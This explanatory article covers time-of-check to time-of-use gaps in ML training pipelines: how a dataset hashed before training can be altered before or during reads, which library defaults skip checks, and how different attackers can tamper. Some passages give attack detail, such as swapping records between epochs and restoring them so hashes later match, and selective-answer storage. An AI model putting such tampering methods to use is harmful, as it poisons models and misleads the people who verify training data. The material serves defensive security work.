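# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in training data: how a dataset can change between verification and use

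## What is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap?

A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between verifying data and using it, during which the data can change. Security researchers abbreviate the term to TOCTOU, or TOCTTOU in older papers. Suppose a machine learning team computes a hash of a million-document dataset on Monday. The hash is a short value that depends on every byte of the dataset. It matches the value that the dataset's publisher posted, and the team logs the match. On Tuesday, someone with access to the storage server replaces one document with another of the same length. On Wednesday, the training program reads the files, including the new document. The log is still correct about Monday's match, but the model has been trained on a dataset that nobody verified.

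A time-of-check to time-of-use gap requires a check, a later and separate read of the data, and someone able to write to the data in between. A program that hashes a copy in its own protected memory and trains on that same copy has no gap, because there is no separate read. A team that makes its storage truly read-only before hashing also avoids the gap, because nobody can change the data afterward. The change doesn't have to be malicious. If a colleague fixes an encoding error between the check and the read, the log no longer describes the data the model was trained on, just as if an attacker had altered it.

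*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) divides the flaw into two conditions. The programming condition is that the interval exists, and the environmental condition is that an attacker can interfere during it. An analyst can find the interval by reading the source code, but whether anyone can exploit it depends on who owns the directories on the machine and which accounts can write to them. So the same training script can be safe on one cluster and exposed on another.

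The standard definition today is MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of software weaknesses. It covers any program that checks a resource and uses it later, if the resource can change in the meantime so that the result of the check no longer holds. GCVE's *CWE-367*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 1,408 vulnerabilities of this kind.

### Origins in operating systems

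The phrase goes back at least to the 1970s. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) examines three commercial systems and describes a "timing window" between when the operating system verifies a value and when it fetches that value from shared storage to act on it. In the main example, a user asks the system to read a record from a file into a buffer and supplies the buffer's address. The system confirms that the address lies in the user's own memory, queues the request because the device is busy, and returns control to the user. The user then overwrites the address with one inside the operating system. When the device becomes free, the system fetches the address again and copies the user's record over its own instructions.

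A less famous example from the same report is more like tampering with a stored dataset. Some systems saved the state of a long job to a file so that the job could restart after an interruption. A user could edit that file before the restart and bring the job back with more privileges than it had started with. The attacker altered content on disk and could take as long as they liked.

Later research concentrated on file names. A program on a Unix system can refer to a file by its path, such as /tmp/X, and the system looks up the path each time the program uses it. Bishop and Dilger's standard case is a program that runs with administrator rights and writes to a file on a user's behalf. The program first checks whether the user may write to /tmp/X, and then opens /tmp/X. Between these steps, an attacker deletes the file and makes its name point to the system's password file. The program then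 overwrites the password file, even though it checked permission for a different file. Bishop and Dilger also noted that an object can change while its name stays the same, and that altering a file's contents is enough if the program only reads it. Someone who swaps a training record changes the data in this way.

*TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) systematically lists 224 pairs of Linux file-system calls in which the first call establishes a fact about a path and the second relies on it. Wei and Pu monitored about 130 common utility programs, found five potential vulnerabilities, and confirmed three with working attacks. One was in rpm, a program that installs software packages. It wrote a temporary script that any user could modify, then started a command shell with administrator rights to run the script. The window for changing the script was only about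 5 milliseconds of a 125-millisecond installation, but on average 85 out of 100 attacks succeeded.

Wei and Pu gave two reasons. First, starting the shell made rpm give up the processor in the middle of the window, which let the attacker's program run. Second, the shell read the script line by line, so a command the attacker appended after the shell opened the file could still execute. The second reason also applies to training, because when a program reads a file over time, the parts it has not yet read can still change.

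Races over file names are still a live problem, and they have become very short. Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, examined a flaw in runc, a program that sets up software containers, where the median window is at most 28 microseconds. Their attack on the vulnerable version succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs. When their testing tool suspended the victim's call until the attacker's change was complete, it succeeded in all 100. For that flaw, timing was most of what stood in the attacker's way. (The tool also helped them find incomplete fixes in other programs, rpm among them.)

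In training, the gap can last as long as the run itself. If a run lasts ten days, its last records sit on disk for that long after the check, about 170 million times as long as rpm's script did. An attacker needs write access but doesn't need lucky scheduling. Altering the records involves no redirected file names. MITRE notes that such cases are seldom reported but are likely to occur in code that attempts to be secure.

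The term is also used for related but different problems elsewhere in AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a flaw in a library for downloading and running image-generating models. The library checked a model's configuration file in one web request and fetched it again in another, which gave the model's owner about 0.3 seconds to insert a reference to malicious code. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to AI agents that look something up, such as a calendar, which then changes before they act on it.

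### Hashes, records and reads

A cryptographic hash function, written H below, takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated output. Given a dataset, finding a different one with the same SHA-256 hash by brute force would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Someone who prepares both versions in advance, such as a malicious publisher, would need about 2¹²⁸, which is still far out of reach. For practical purposes, equal hashes mean equal data. A stronger hash function would not have prevented the team in the example from training on the wrong document.

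A hash computed to identify the exact content of data is called a measurement. The team compares it with a trusted reference value, here the hash that the publisher posted. A check can also take other forms, such as a scan for malware or toxic text. The same gap exists there, because a scan describes the data only as it was when the scanner read it.

Training programs treat a dataset as a collection of records. A record might be one document, one labelled image or a fixed-length sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The data loader picks records, usually in random order, groups them into batches and passes them to the training computation. One complete pass over the dataset is an epoch. Image classifiers often train for dozens of epochs, while large language models may train on most of their data only once. When training lasts several epochs, the loader returns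 to each record, which may have changed since the previous epoch.

The loader can read a small dataset from disk once and keep it in memory. Large datasets don't fit in memory. The Pile, a text collection for training language models, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Common libraries therefore use memory-mapped datasets, as Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAL\*M*, a system for proving facts about how someone trained a model. The file stays on disk, and the operating system gives the loader a range of memory addresses that represent the file's contents. When the loader reads from an address, the operating system fetches the corresponding piece of the file.

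The operating system keeps recently fetched data in a part of memory called the page cache to make repeat reads fast. When memory runs short, it drops some of that data, and the next read goes back to the disk. The program can detect this only by timing the read. A record that it read safely in the first epoch may therefore come from the disk again in the second. The cache also doesn't protect against an ordinary write on the same machine, because the system updates the cached copy too. If someone alters the disk without going through the operating system, the program keeps getting the old bytes until the system drops them from the cache, and the next read returns the new ones.

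All this takes time even when no training is involved. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, computing the distribution of one attribute, such as word length, took about five and a half hours on BookCorpus, a collection of text from novels. That was before they added any integrity measurement.

### Proving what happened to someone else

An outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, often also wants to know what a model learned from. The party that makes a claim about its training run is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. The verifier usually cannot watch the run and has to consider that the prover may be lying.

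Hardware offers some help through trusted execution environments. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory other software on the machine cannot directly read or write, even software that the machine's owner controls. Recent processors can place a whole virtual machine inside such an environment, and some graphics processors can join it, but the disk remains outside. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software ran inside and which measurements it recorded.

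De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, set out the basic exchange for small embedded devices. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, the challenge. A protected component on the device computes

token = MAC(K, challenge ‖ memory),

where MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of hash that only a holder of the secret key K can compute, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The device returns the token, and the verifier compares it with the token that the expected memory contents would give. The challenge prevents the device from sending an old answer. Larger systems typically use a digital signature, so that anyone with the public key can check the statement.

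A genuine signature on a dataset's hash doesn't prove that the system trained on the same data. If the software inside the protected environment hashes the dataset on Monday and reads it again from the disk on Wednesday, the hardware will sign Monday's hash even if the data has changed since then. Chantasantitam and colleagues identify this mismatch between the data measured and the data used as a TOCTOU attack on memory-mapped datasets. They assume that the attacker controls the host machine and can change anything on its disk at any time.

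### The missing premise

Write D(t) for the contents of the dataset on disk at time t, and r for the reference value. Monday's check, at time t₁, establishes

H(D(t₁)) = r.

Training consumes D(t₂), the contents at a later time t₂. The team would like to conclude that the model learned from the data with hash r. For that it needs a further premise:

D(t₂) = D(t₁).

The measured dataset is the bytes from which the team computed the hash, and the used dataset is the bytes that reached the training computation. The hash alone cannot establish that the two are the same. That conclusion also requires assuming that neither a storage fault nor anyone with write access changed the data between t₁ and t₂. The gap is dangerous because people draw conclusions about the used dataset from evidence about the measured one.

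*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a training pipeline with a check much like Monday's. Before loading any data, the trainer verifies the top of a tree of hashes, a single value that commits to all samples and their labels, and aborts on a mismatch. This stops an attacker who flipped a label before the check. If the program then keeps reading files from disk for a week, something else has to support the assumption that they haven't changed since the check. *Proof-Gated Publication* (Khan, 2026), which is about publishing data tables, has the program hash the exact bytes again just before publishing them. This works well when the data is used in a single event, but training uses it over a period of time.

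A more exact statement has to give every read its own time. Let d(i, t) be record i as it stands at time t, and suppose the loader makes n reads, fetching record i₁ at time u₁, record i₂ at time u₂, and so on. The used dataset is the sequence d(i₁, u₁), …, d(iₙ, uₙ), and the premise becomes

d(iₖ, uₖ) = d(iₖ, t₁) for every k from 1 to n.

With a million records and three epochs, that is three million equalities, and the attacker has to break only one. The used dataset may also match nothing that ever stood on disk at one moment. If someone replaces two records on Thursday, and the loader fetched the first on Wednesday and fetches the second on Friday, the model sees the old version of one and the new version of the other. (Even if all the equalities hold, the loader may have skipped some records or read others twice, so a full account of the used dataset also needs the list of reads.)

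Checking a dataset takes time, just as using it does. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 800 gigabytes takes over thirteen minutes, and a file that the hashing program read in the first minute can change in the second minute. A match confirms only what the program read, and the data on the disk may already differ by the time the program finishes. The gap opens for each byte as soon as the program has read it.

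MITRE lists rechecking after use among its mitigations. For a dataset, this means hashing it again after training, which catches a replacement that is still there but misses one if the attacker has put the original record back. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built their formal definition around this kind of temporary change, in their case malware that deletes itself before the next inspection. The verifier picks a starting time t₀, and the attacker wins if the verifier later accepts a token for the expected contents although the memory differed from them at some moment since t₀. A scheme is secure if every realistic attacker has only a negligible probability of winning.

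Checking often enough to meet that standard takes too much computation. In the paper's example, measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, and the fastest malware needs one million cycles to arrive, act and disappear. Measuring often enough to catch it leaves a device less than 22% of its cycles for its actual work. The ratio is worse for a training run, because each full hash of a large dataset takes minutes, while an attacker who can predict or observe the loader's reads needs the false record on disk for only a fraction of a second.

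## Where in a training pipeline does the gap open?

The gap opens wherever a program checks data, leaves it on disk and reads it again later. A text dataset goes through several such points before a model learns from it. Suppose the team from the Monday example downloads a compressed text collection, unpacks it, converts it to a format that loads quickly, and turns the text into tokens. The training program then maps the token file into memory, shuffles the records and reads them for three epochs. With common tools at their default settings, the checks look roughly like this:

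| Step | Most recent check | What a program reads next |
|---|---|---|
| Download | None on the content, unless the team turns checksums on | The downloaded archive |
| Unpack | The archive, if anything | The unpacked text files |
| Convert | The number of splits and samples | The converted files in a cache |
| Tokenise | A fingerprint of the earlier processing steps | The token file and its index |
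| Memory-map | The first nine bytes of the index | Pieces of the token file, as the program touches them |
| Shuffle | The settings behind the reading order | The saved reading order |
| Later epochs | Nothing further | The same pieces again, from memory or disk |

The publisher's hash is useful only for the stages at the top of the table, before the archive is unpacked. Unpacking, conversion and tokenisation each produce new files with different bytes, so the team can't verify a token file against the original archive's hash.

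### Download and unpacking

Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, maintains Datasets, a library for downloading and preparing datasets. Its *Builder classes* reference page from November 2025 lists three verification modes. `ALL_CHECKS` includes checks on the number and checksums of the downloaded files. The default, `BASIC_CHECKS`, skips the downloaded files to avoid slowing the first load, and `NO_CHECKS` turns off all checks. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* still listed SHA-256 checksums as off by default.

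By default, the library mainly checks that the dataset has the expected splits (training, validation and test) and the expected number of samples in each. It would accept the document that someone replaced on Tuesday, because there are still a million documents. When a check fails, the documentation suggests that the dataset's author probably changed the files, and gives a setting, `no_checks`, for ignoring the error. An engineer who uses it to get past one error loses the other checks too.

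Turning checksums on doesn't close the gap, because the program has to open the downloaded files again to convert them. The `check_hash` function in torchdata 0.9, a data-loading library from the PyTorch project, has the same problem. In PyTorch's example, the function reads a whole file to compare its hash with the reference value, rewinds to the beginning and passes the open file to the next function. That function then reads the text again without a second check.

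Unpacking an archive creates another set of files. Hugging Face's library reuses a folder it unpacked earlier unless the team sets an option to extract the archive again. Hashing the archive again therefore doesn't check the text files the program reads, which may have been on the disk for a month.

MosaicML's Streaming library divides a dataset into files called shards and downloads them from cloud storage during training. To have the shards checked, users have to name a hash function in a setting called `validate_hash`, which is empty by default in MosaicML's code from May 2024. MosaicML's *Shard Retrieval* warns that this check may slow down loading.

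MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.stream*, in a copy from March 2026, shows that when the setting is on, the program hashes only shards that it has to download or decompress. It first looks for the unpacked shard on the local disk and, if it finds the file, uses it without computing a hash. A run that restarts after a crash therefore accepts whatever unpacked shards are already there.

For compressed shards, the code reads the file into memory, then hashes and decompresses that same copy, so swapping the file on disk between those steps has no effect. It then writes the decompressed shard to disk, and the training program later reads this new file without checking it. By default, the library also deletes the compressed shard, so the file with the verified hash no longer exists.

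Limiting local storage can lead to more checks. The library deletes shards when it reaches the limit and downloads them again when it needs them. With `validate_hash` on, it checks each new download.

### Conversion and cached copies

Hugging Face's library converts downloaded files to Arrow, a table format that programs can map directly into memory. It caches the converted files separately from the downloads, as described in Hugging Face's *Cache management*. Later runs reuse both by default. This can save hours of processing, but a training run in June may start from a file that a colleague's script wrote in March.

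To find the right file, the library gives each state of a dataset a fingerprint. According to Hugging Face's *The cache*, which covers version 4.8.4, the first fingerprint is a hash of the Arrow data. Each processing step then combines the previous fingerprint with a hash of the function that the user applied. If f₀ is the first fingerprint and gₖ is the function in step k, the rule is roughly

fₖ = H(fₖ₋₁ ‖ H(gₖ)).

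The output of step k doesn't appear in this formula. If the team tokenises the same text with the same function as last month, it gets the same fingerprint, and the library loads last month's result from the cache. Editing that result in the meantime doesn't change its fingerprint. This is reasonable for a cache, which is meant to avoid redoing work, but a matching fingerprint doesn't verify the cached bytes.

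The cache can also supply the wrong data by accident. When `load_dataset()` couldn't reach Hugging Face's servers, it ignored the version the user had asked for and returned the most recently modified one in the cache, according to an April 2026 pull request recorded in Hugging Face's *github issues*. Developers had not yet merged the fix at that point.

A team can link a dataset's hashes from before and after a conversion by computing both in one protected run. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this for preprocessing. Their signed statement contains a hash of the input dataset, a hash of the output dataset and a measurement of the software that turned one into the other. The output needs another check when the training program reads it back from disk.

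### Token files

Developers of large language models usually tokenise their text once and store the result as arrays of numbers. In Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training such models, a dataset consists of a `.bin` file with the tokens and an `.idx` file that records where each sequence begins. The index fields listed in *datasets package*, NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.18.0, do not include a checksum. They are a header, a version, the number type, the number of sequences and documents, and the length and position of each sequence.

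GitCode's *indexed dataset*, a port of NVIDIA's code, compares the first nine bytes of the index with a fixed header when it opens the file. This catches a file of the wrong type, but not a changed token. Elsewhere in NVIDIA's library, *core.dist_checkpointing.validation* (version 0.17.1) defines SHA-256 as the hash algorithm and `integrity.json` as a file name for checking saved copies of a model.

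Megatron Core memory-maps the `.bin` file by default, according to NVIDIA's *core.datasets.indexed_dataset*, a reference page from February 2026. The function that reads tokens takes a data type, a count and a starting position, but no expected hash, so a team that wants to verify each read has to add its own check.

Some training libraries compute what looks like a dataset hash but covers much less. OLMo-core, the library behind the Allen Institute for AI's open language models, gives each dataset a fingerprint for comparing its contents with those of another. In a June 2026 copy of *Source code for olmo_core.data.numpy_dataset*, the fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash of settings such as the vocabulary size, plus each file's name and size, but not the tokens themselves. Each token takes two bytes by default, so someone can replace a 500-token passage with any other 500-token passage without changing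 the fingerprint.

*Datasig*, which the security company Trail of Bits released in 2025, computes its fingerprint from the records themselves. But it is designed to estimate how similar two datasets are, so it is suitable for finding related datasets but not for detecting a single altered record. It applies 400 different hash functions to the records and keeps the smallest value from each. If someone replaces one record out of a million, each smallest value has about a two in a million chance of changing, so the chance that any of the 400 changes is only about 0.08%.

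### The reading order

Megatron Core also builds three lists that set the order in which the loader reads the tokens. The document index puts the documents in random order and repeats them for as many epochs as the run needs. The sample index cuts this sequence into samples of equal length, and the shuffle index puts the samples in random order. The library saves the lists as files and reuses them in later runs.

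In GitCode's *megatron dataset*, another port of the code, the hash that identifies these files covers the dataset's path, the number of samples, the split and some settings, but not the tokens. If someone replaces the token file but keeps its path, the program will use the old lists with the new data.

The lists may be on disk for a while before training starts. NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale*, a guide from June 2026, recommends building them in a separate step for large jobs, because otherwise one process builds them while all the others wait, which would leave 4,095 GPUs idle on a job with 512 machines. NVIDIA also recommends a setting for such jobs that skips some file checks at startup. The reason is speed, as it is for Hugging Face's and MosaicML's defaults.

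Hashing only the `.bin` file is not enough, because someone who edits the document index can make the loader read one document twice and skip another without changing any tokens. An attacker who can read the saved lists but not edit them can still learn the order of the whole run, estimate when the loader will reach a particular document, and change that document shortly before.

Cutting up the text this way can also mix two versions of a document. In NVIDIA's worked example, a sample holds 1,024 tokens, so a 1,536-token document fills one sample and its last 512 tokens go into another. After shuffling, the loader fetches the beginning of the document second and the end fifth. If someone replaces the document between those two reads, the model trains on the beginning of the old text and the end of the new one.

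### Why the same position can return different bytes

In each later epoch, the loader rereads the same positions in the token file, and anything the page cache has dropped comes from the disk. The operating system manages this cache in fixed-size pieces called pages, commonly 4 kilobytes each. A record of 8,192 two-byte tokens takes up at least four pages, and the system can drop and reload each one separately, so a single record can contain both old and new data if the file on disk has changed.

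To estimate how often the loader goes back to the disk, take an 800 GB dataset, about the size of the Pile, and a machine with 512 GB of memory, as in the tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues. Suppose, generously, that the operating system can use all the memory for the page cache. A team hashes the whole dataset and then trains for three epochs, in a new random order each time.

At the start of each epoch, memory holds at most 512 GB of the dataset, so the machine must read the other 288 GB from disk during the epoch, whatever its caching policy. Over three epochs, it reads at least 864 GB from disk after the check.

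The real figure is likely to be higher, because the system can't predict which records the loader will read next. Suppose it always drops the data that the program read longest ago (real operating systems use more complicated rules). A record then stays in memory only if the program reads less than 512 GB of other data before returning to it.

Let x be the fraction of the previous pass that came before the record, and y the fraction of the current pass that comes before it. Between the two reads, the program touches everything except the data that came before the record last time and comes after it this time. With independent random orders, the untouched fraction is x(1 − y). The record is still in memory if the program has touched at most 512/800 = 0.64 of the dataset, which means

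x(1 − y) ≥ 0.36.

Since x and y are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

1 − 0.36 + 0.36 ln 0.36 ≈ 0.27.

The other 73% of reads go to the disk, about 582 GB per epoch or 1,747 GB over the three epochs. (For the first epoch, the hashing pass counts as the previous pass.) Under the same rule, only about one record in 100,000 stays in memory from the check to the end of training, and the loader rereads the rest from the disk at least once.

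Less memory makes this worse. The virtual machine in the tests had only 128 GB, for which the same calculation gives 789 GB out of 800 per epoch. A fixed reading order would also be worse than a random one. The program would always read about 800 GB of other records before returning to a given record, so this rule would never keep a record long enough to reuse it, and all 2,400 GB would come from the disk.

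Now suppose that each epoch takes four days and the attacker controls the storage server. The loader reads a record on day 2. The attacker replaces the record on day 3, and the loader reads it again on day 6. If the training machine has dropped the old bytes by then, the model gets the replacement. The attacker restores the original on day 7, in time for the third epoch. The model has now learned from the original, the replacement and the original again, and a hash of the files after training matches the hash from before. (A storage device that answers differently on a second read would have the same effect.)

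NVIDIA describes access to the data after startup as read-only, but this means only that the training processes don't write to the files. Other programs can still change them if their accounts have write permission.

Reading from cloud storage causes the same problem, even though no page cache is involved. For data in Amazon S3, Megatron Core downloads the token file in 256 MB chunks and keeps the most recent chunk in memory. To read a position outside that chunk, the loader downloads another one. An 800 GB file has about 3,100 such chunks, so with shuffled reads almost every sample requires a new download. In the second epoch, the loader downloads the whole dataset again, and nothing in the documented interface compares the new bytes with the old ones.

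If a dataset fits in memory, loading it there once avoids all these repeat reads. Hugging Face's library has an `in_memory` setting that copies the data into memory, but it is off by default. *datasets 5.2.0* (November 2026) still presents memory-mapped storage as the way to work with data larger than memory. For smaller datasets, Chantasantitam and colleagues load everything into protected memory, hash it once and use that copy for the whole run.

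### The double fetch

For larger datasets, the natural solution is to hash each record when the loader reads it. Suppose the team has a reference value for every record, and its loader does the following:

1. Find the memory addresses that represent record i in the mapped file.
2. Hash the bytes at those addresses and compare the result with the reference value.
3. Copy the bytes at those addresses into the training batch.

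A gap remains because the program reads the mapped file in step 2 and again in step 3. If the bytes change between the two reads, the program verifies the old record but passes the new one to the model. Security researchers call this a double fetch. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (Schwarz, Gruss and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a time-of-check to time-of-use bug that occurs when a program accesses shared memory twice.

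In their main example, a user's program passes a piece of text to the operating system, which counts the characters, reserves that much space and then copies the text. Between the count and the copy, another part of the program overwrites the character that marks the end of the text, so the copy runs past the reserved space and corrupts memory. In a data loader, the wrong record would usually be the same length as the right one and nothing would crash, so the error would be harder to notice.

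The interval is very short, perhaps a few microseconds for a small record. Attackers used to switch the value back and forth as fast as possible, hoping to hit the right moment. Schwarz and colleagues found a more reliable method. Their program measures how quickly it can access the shared data to detect when the victim has first read it, then immediately changes the data. They also used this timing method to detect double fetches inside SGX and TrustZone, two trusted execution environments.

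This method needs an attacker on the same machine who shares memory with the loader. Someone who can only change the disk has a much harder time, because the operating system would have to drop the page in the microseconds between the hash and the copy. But if the loader hashes a whole shard first and reads individual records from it later, even that attacker may have minutes or hours.

The remedy is to read the mapped file only once:

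1. Copy record i from the mapped file into private memory, which nobody outside the program can write to.
2. Hash the copy and compare the result with the reference value.
3. Train on the copy.

The program checks that the hash of the copy, H(b), equals the reference value rᵢ and then trains on b, so it uses the same bytes it checked. If someone changes the file while the program is copying it, the copy may contain half of the old record and half of the new one, but then its hash won't match and the program will reject it.

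The copy has to be a real one, and this is easy to get wrong in Python because numerical libraries often return a view, an object that looks like a separate array but refers to the original memory. In an old version of Megatron, preserved in a code repository at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States, the function that fetches a record creates a view of the mapped file. The function originally converted the tokens to 64-bit integers if they were stored in another format, which produced a separate copy. A change removed the four lines containing that conversion, so the function returned the view itself. Code that hashed the returned array would then have been hashing the mapped file instead of a private copy.

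A private memory mapping is not enough either. It keeps the program's own changes from reaching the file, but the operating system makes a private copy of a page only when the program writes to it, so a loader that only reads never gets one.

Copying usually adds little overhead, because most loaders already copy records when they assemble a batch. They only have to make that copy before computing the hash.

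## Who can change the data after the check, and how?

An outsider can change the data with a stolen password, and an employee can do it with their own account. A cloud provider can leave the stored files unchanged but send different bytes when the training program reads them. Whoever trains the model may also change the data to mislead a regulator or a customer about what the model learned from. Each controls different parts of the system, so permissions, logs and encryption work against only some of them.

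To compare them, suppose a dataset has five records, A to E, all of the same length and stored in that order. The team hashes the file, confirms that the hash matches the reference value, and trains for two epochs. The attacker has written a false record, X. C₀ is an older version of C that contains a patient's name, which the publisher has since removed.

### Six ways to change five records

| Change | What the loader receives | Effect on the used dataset |
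|---|---|---|
| Replace | A B X D E | Contains a record that nobody checked, and C is missing |
| Reorder | A C B D E | Has the right records in the wrong positions |
| Repeat | A B B D E | Counts B twice, and C is missing |
| Omit | A B D E | Is one record short |
| Roll back | A B C₀ D E | Contains a record that was valid last month |
| Answer selectively | A B C D E on one read, A B X D E on another | Depends on which read reached the model |

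X is the only record here that the publisher never approved. Repeating, reordering or omitting records adds no unapproved ones, so a loader that only checks each record against a list of approved records will accept A B B D E.

An attacker who wants to remove one record from a stored file will often overwrite it with a copy of another. If the attacker deletes C, the index still lists five positions but the file ends early, so the loader will probably crash. Overwriting C with a second copy of B keeps the file the same length.

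Swapping B and C may make no difference, because the loader shuffles the records anyway. But if they are images whose labels are listed in order in a separate file, each image now has the other's label. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that the order of training can also affect a model's fairness, so their system combines each record with its position before hashing it.

A publisher's signature doesn't prevent rollback to an older version, because the old version's signature is still valid. The loader also needs a trustworthy way to determine which version is current.

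The other changes leave a wrong file on the disk for at least a while, but selective answers leave no wrong file to find. The hashing program gets A B C D E on every read, while the training program gets X.

### Outsiders with write access

The simplest way to get in is to use someone else's password. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on training systems that IBM's X-Force Red team has carried out for clients who wanted to test their security. All of the attacks rely on valid credentials. In the scenarios, the attackers find these in a shared folder, in a public GitHub account and in plain text inside a data scientist's notebook. A machine that runs training code may also hold the passwords to the company's main data stores.

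Hawkins's team stole and replaced trained models, not datasets. In one scenario, the account needed only read and write access to the cloud storage and read access to the training service. An attacker with the same access to the storage that holds the five records could replace C with X.

Restricting write permissions is the best protection against changes after the check. Training programs only need to read the data, so a team can limit writing to a single account that prepares datasets. Most stolen passwords then can't be used to change the data. Logs also help detect changes. To catch someone replacing a model, Hawkins searches them for an account that lists, downloads and uploads model files within 24 hours. A finished dataset is easier to monitor because nobody should be writing to it, so a single write after the check is enough reason to investigate.

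Encrypting the disks does very little to prevent changes after the check. It protects the data if someone steals a drive, but the storage system decrypts files for anyone who logs in with the right account, and it will encrypt the altered data X just as it encrypted the checked data C.

### Software flaws that expose training storage

Some outsiders don't need a password, because a software flaw lets them bypass the permissions. One example is CVE-2024-0132 (its number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities), a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives programs running in containers access to a machine's GPUs. According to NVIDIA's description in NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024), in version 1.16.1 and earlier with the default configuration, a specially crafted container could gain access to the host machine's file system, which could allow data tampering. The flaw was itself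 a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, though it was in the toolkit, not in a data loader.

The cloud security company Wiz found the flaw while investigating whether customers of AI services who share a GPU could reach each other's models, prompts or datasets. Its researchers had noticed that these services tend to run customers' models and training jobs in containers on shared machines. The flaw at first gave an attacker only read access to the host's files, but Wiz found that an attacker could use that access to take full control of the machine. Wiz reported the flaw on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on September 26. *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10.

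More flaws in the same toolkit followed:

- In February 2025, a second time-of-check to time-of-use flaw again exposed all the host's files to a crafted container. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-23359*, it affected versions up to 1.17.3.
- Another flaw from 2025, described in NIST's *CVE-2025-23266 Detail*, let attackers run their own code with elevated permissions through the steps that start a container.
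- In July 2026, Red Hat's *Bug 2496027 (CVE-2026-24260)* (2026) recorded yet another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists data tampering among its possible effects and version 1.19.1 as the fix.

An attacker who controls the host can alter any copy of the dataset on the host's disks. If the main copy is on a separate storage server and the host has read-only access to it, this attacker cannot change that copy. But the attacker can still change the local copy that the loader uses, so the model may learn from altered data.

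Flaws in the storage software are a more direct route. NVIDIA's *In-depth overview* describes AIStore, a storage system that NVIDIA also develops, for AI training on petabytes of data. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA AIStore AuthN Hard-coded Credentials Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the software contained fixed login credentials that let remote attackers get past its login system. *CVE-2025-33186* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates this kind of flaw 8.8 for severity. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24270* (2026) listed another way around AIStore's authentication, rated 9.8. Both entries mention data tampering as a possible result.

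These notices describe what an attacker could do, but none reports a case of someone altering training data. They still show that correct permissions may not be enough. Logs remain useful after such a break-in only if the system sends them to another machine that the attacker can't reach.

### Insiders and storage administrators

An insider doesn't have to break in and may know exactly when the team hashes its data and when training starts. In 2024, TikTok's owner ByteDance sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with a model-training project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with resource allocation. ByteDance says the tampering didn't affect its official projects. The alleged tampering involved code, not data, but an attack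 on the five records would also require only legitimate access and a grievance.

Ordinary permissions stop an intern who has no reason to write to the dataset, but a storage administrator can change the permissions. An administrator can also restore last month's backup with a routine command, which replaces C with C₀. This can easily happen by accident. Logs help if someone else keeps them, because an administrator could otherwise edit them. For the same reason, the person who runs the storage shouldn't be able to change the reference values.

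Encryption is more useful against an administrator than against an outsider with a stolen password, provided the team encrypts the records before uploading them and keeps the key to itself. Without the key, the administrator can't write a readable replacement record. With basic encryption, however, altered data may still decrypt to nonsense that the loader passes on to the model. Authenticated encryption prevents this by attaching a short tag to each record, which only someone with the key can compute. The loader rejects any record whose tag doesn't match.

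However, the encrypted C₀ has a valid tag too, because the team made it with the same key. The administrator can put it back without being able to read it. Copying the encrypted B over C also works, unless the tag covers the record's position as well as its contents.

### Storage that gives different answers

*Read It Twice! A mass-storage-based TOCTTOU attack* (Mulliner and Michéle, 2012) provides the clearest demonstration of selective answers. It describes an attack on a Samsung television that could install apps from a USB drive. Each app came with a description file that named its category. The television accepted apps in categories such as Wellness, which ran in Adobe Flash with limited privileges. It rejected unsigned games because games ran as native code with full control of the system.

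The television read the description file to check the app's category. If the user then chose to install the app, the television copied the whole folder to internal memory without checking the category again. It also didn't require a signature when it later started an app from internal memory. So an app that was in the Wellness category during the check and in the Game category during the copy would run with full control.

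Mulliner and Michéle built a device that could make this switch, a small Linux computer that behaved like a USB drive. It held two versions of the drive's contents, which differed only in the category listed in one app's description file. Whenever the television requested a block of data, software on the device worked out which file the block belonged to and counted how often the television had read the description files. When the count reached a preset number, the device began supplying data from the second version.

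For this to work, every file had to occupy the same blocks in both versions, because the television had read the drive's table of files from the first version and kept using it to request blocks by number. The altered file probably also had to be the same size as the original. Mulliner and Michéle could keep the layout the same by copying the first version and editing the copy.

Switching versions could work only if the television also read the file from the device twice. At first, the device's log showed only one request for the description file, because the television used the operating system's cached copy when it installed the app.

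Mulliner and Michéle solved this by adding a second app, whose description file they padded with spaces to 260 megabytes, a size they found by trial and error. The television had only 290 megabytes of memory, so reading this file pushed the earlier blocks out of the cache. During installation, the television requested the first app's description again and received the version with the category Game. Their code then ran with full control of the television and could turn off the signature check for firmware updates.

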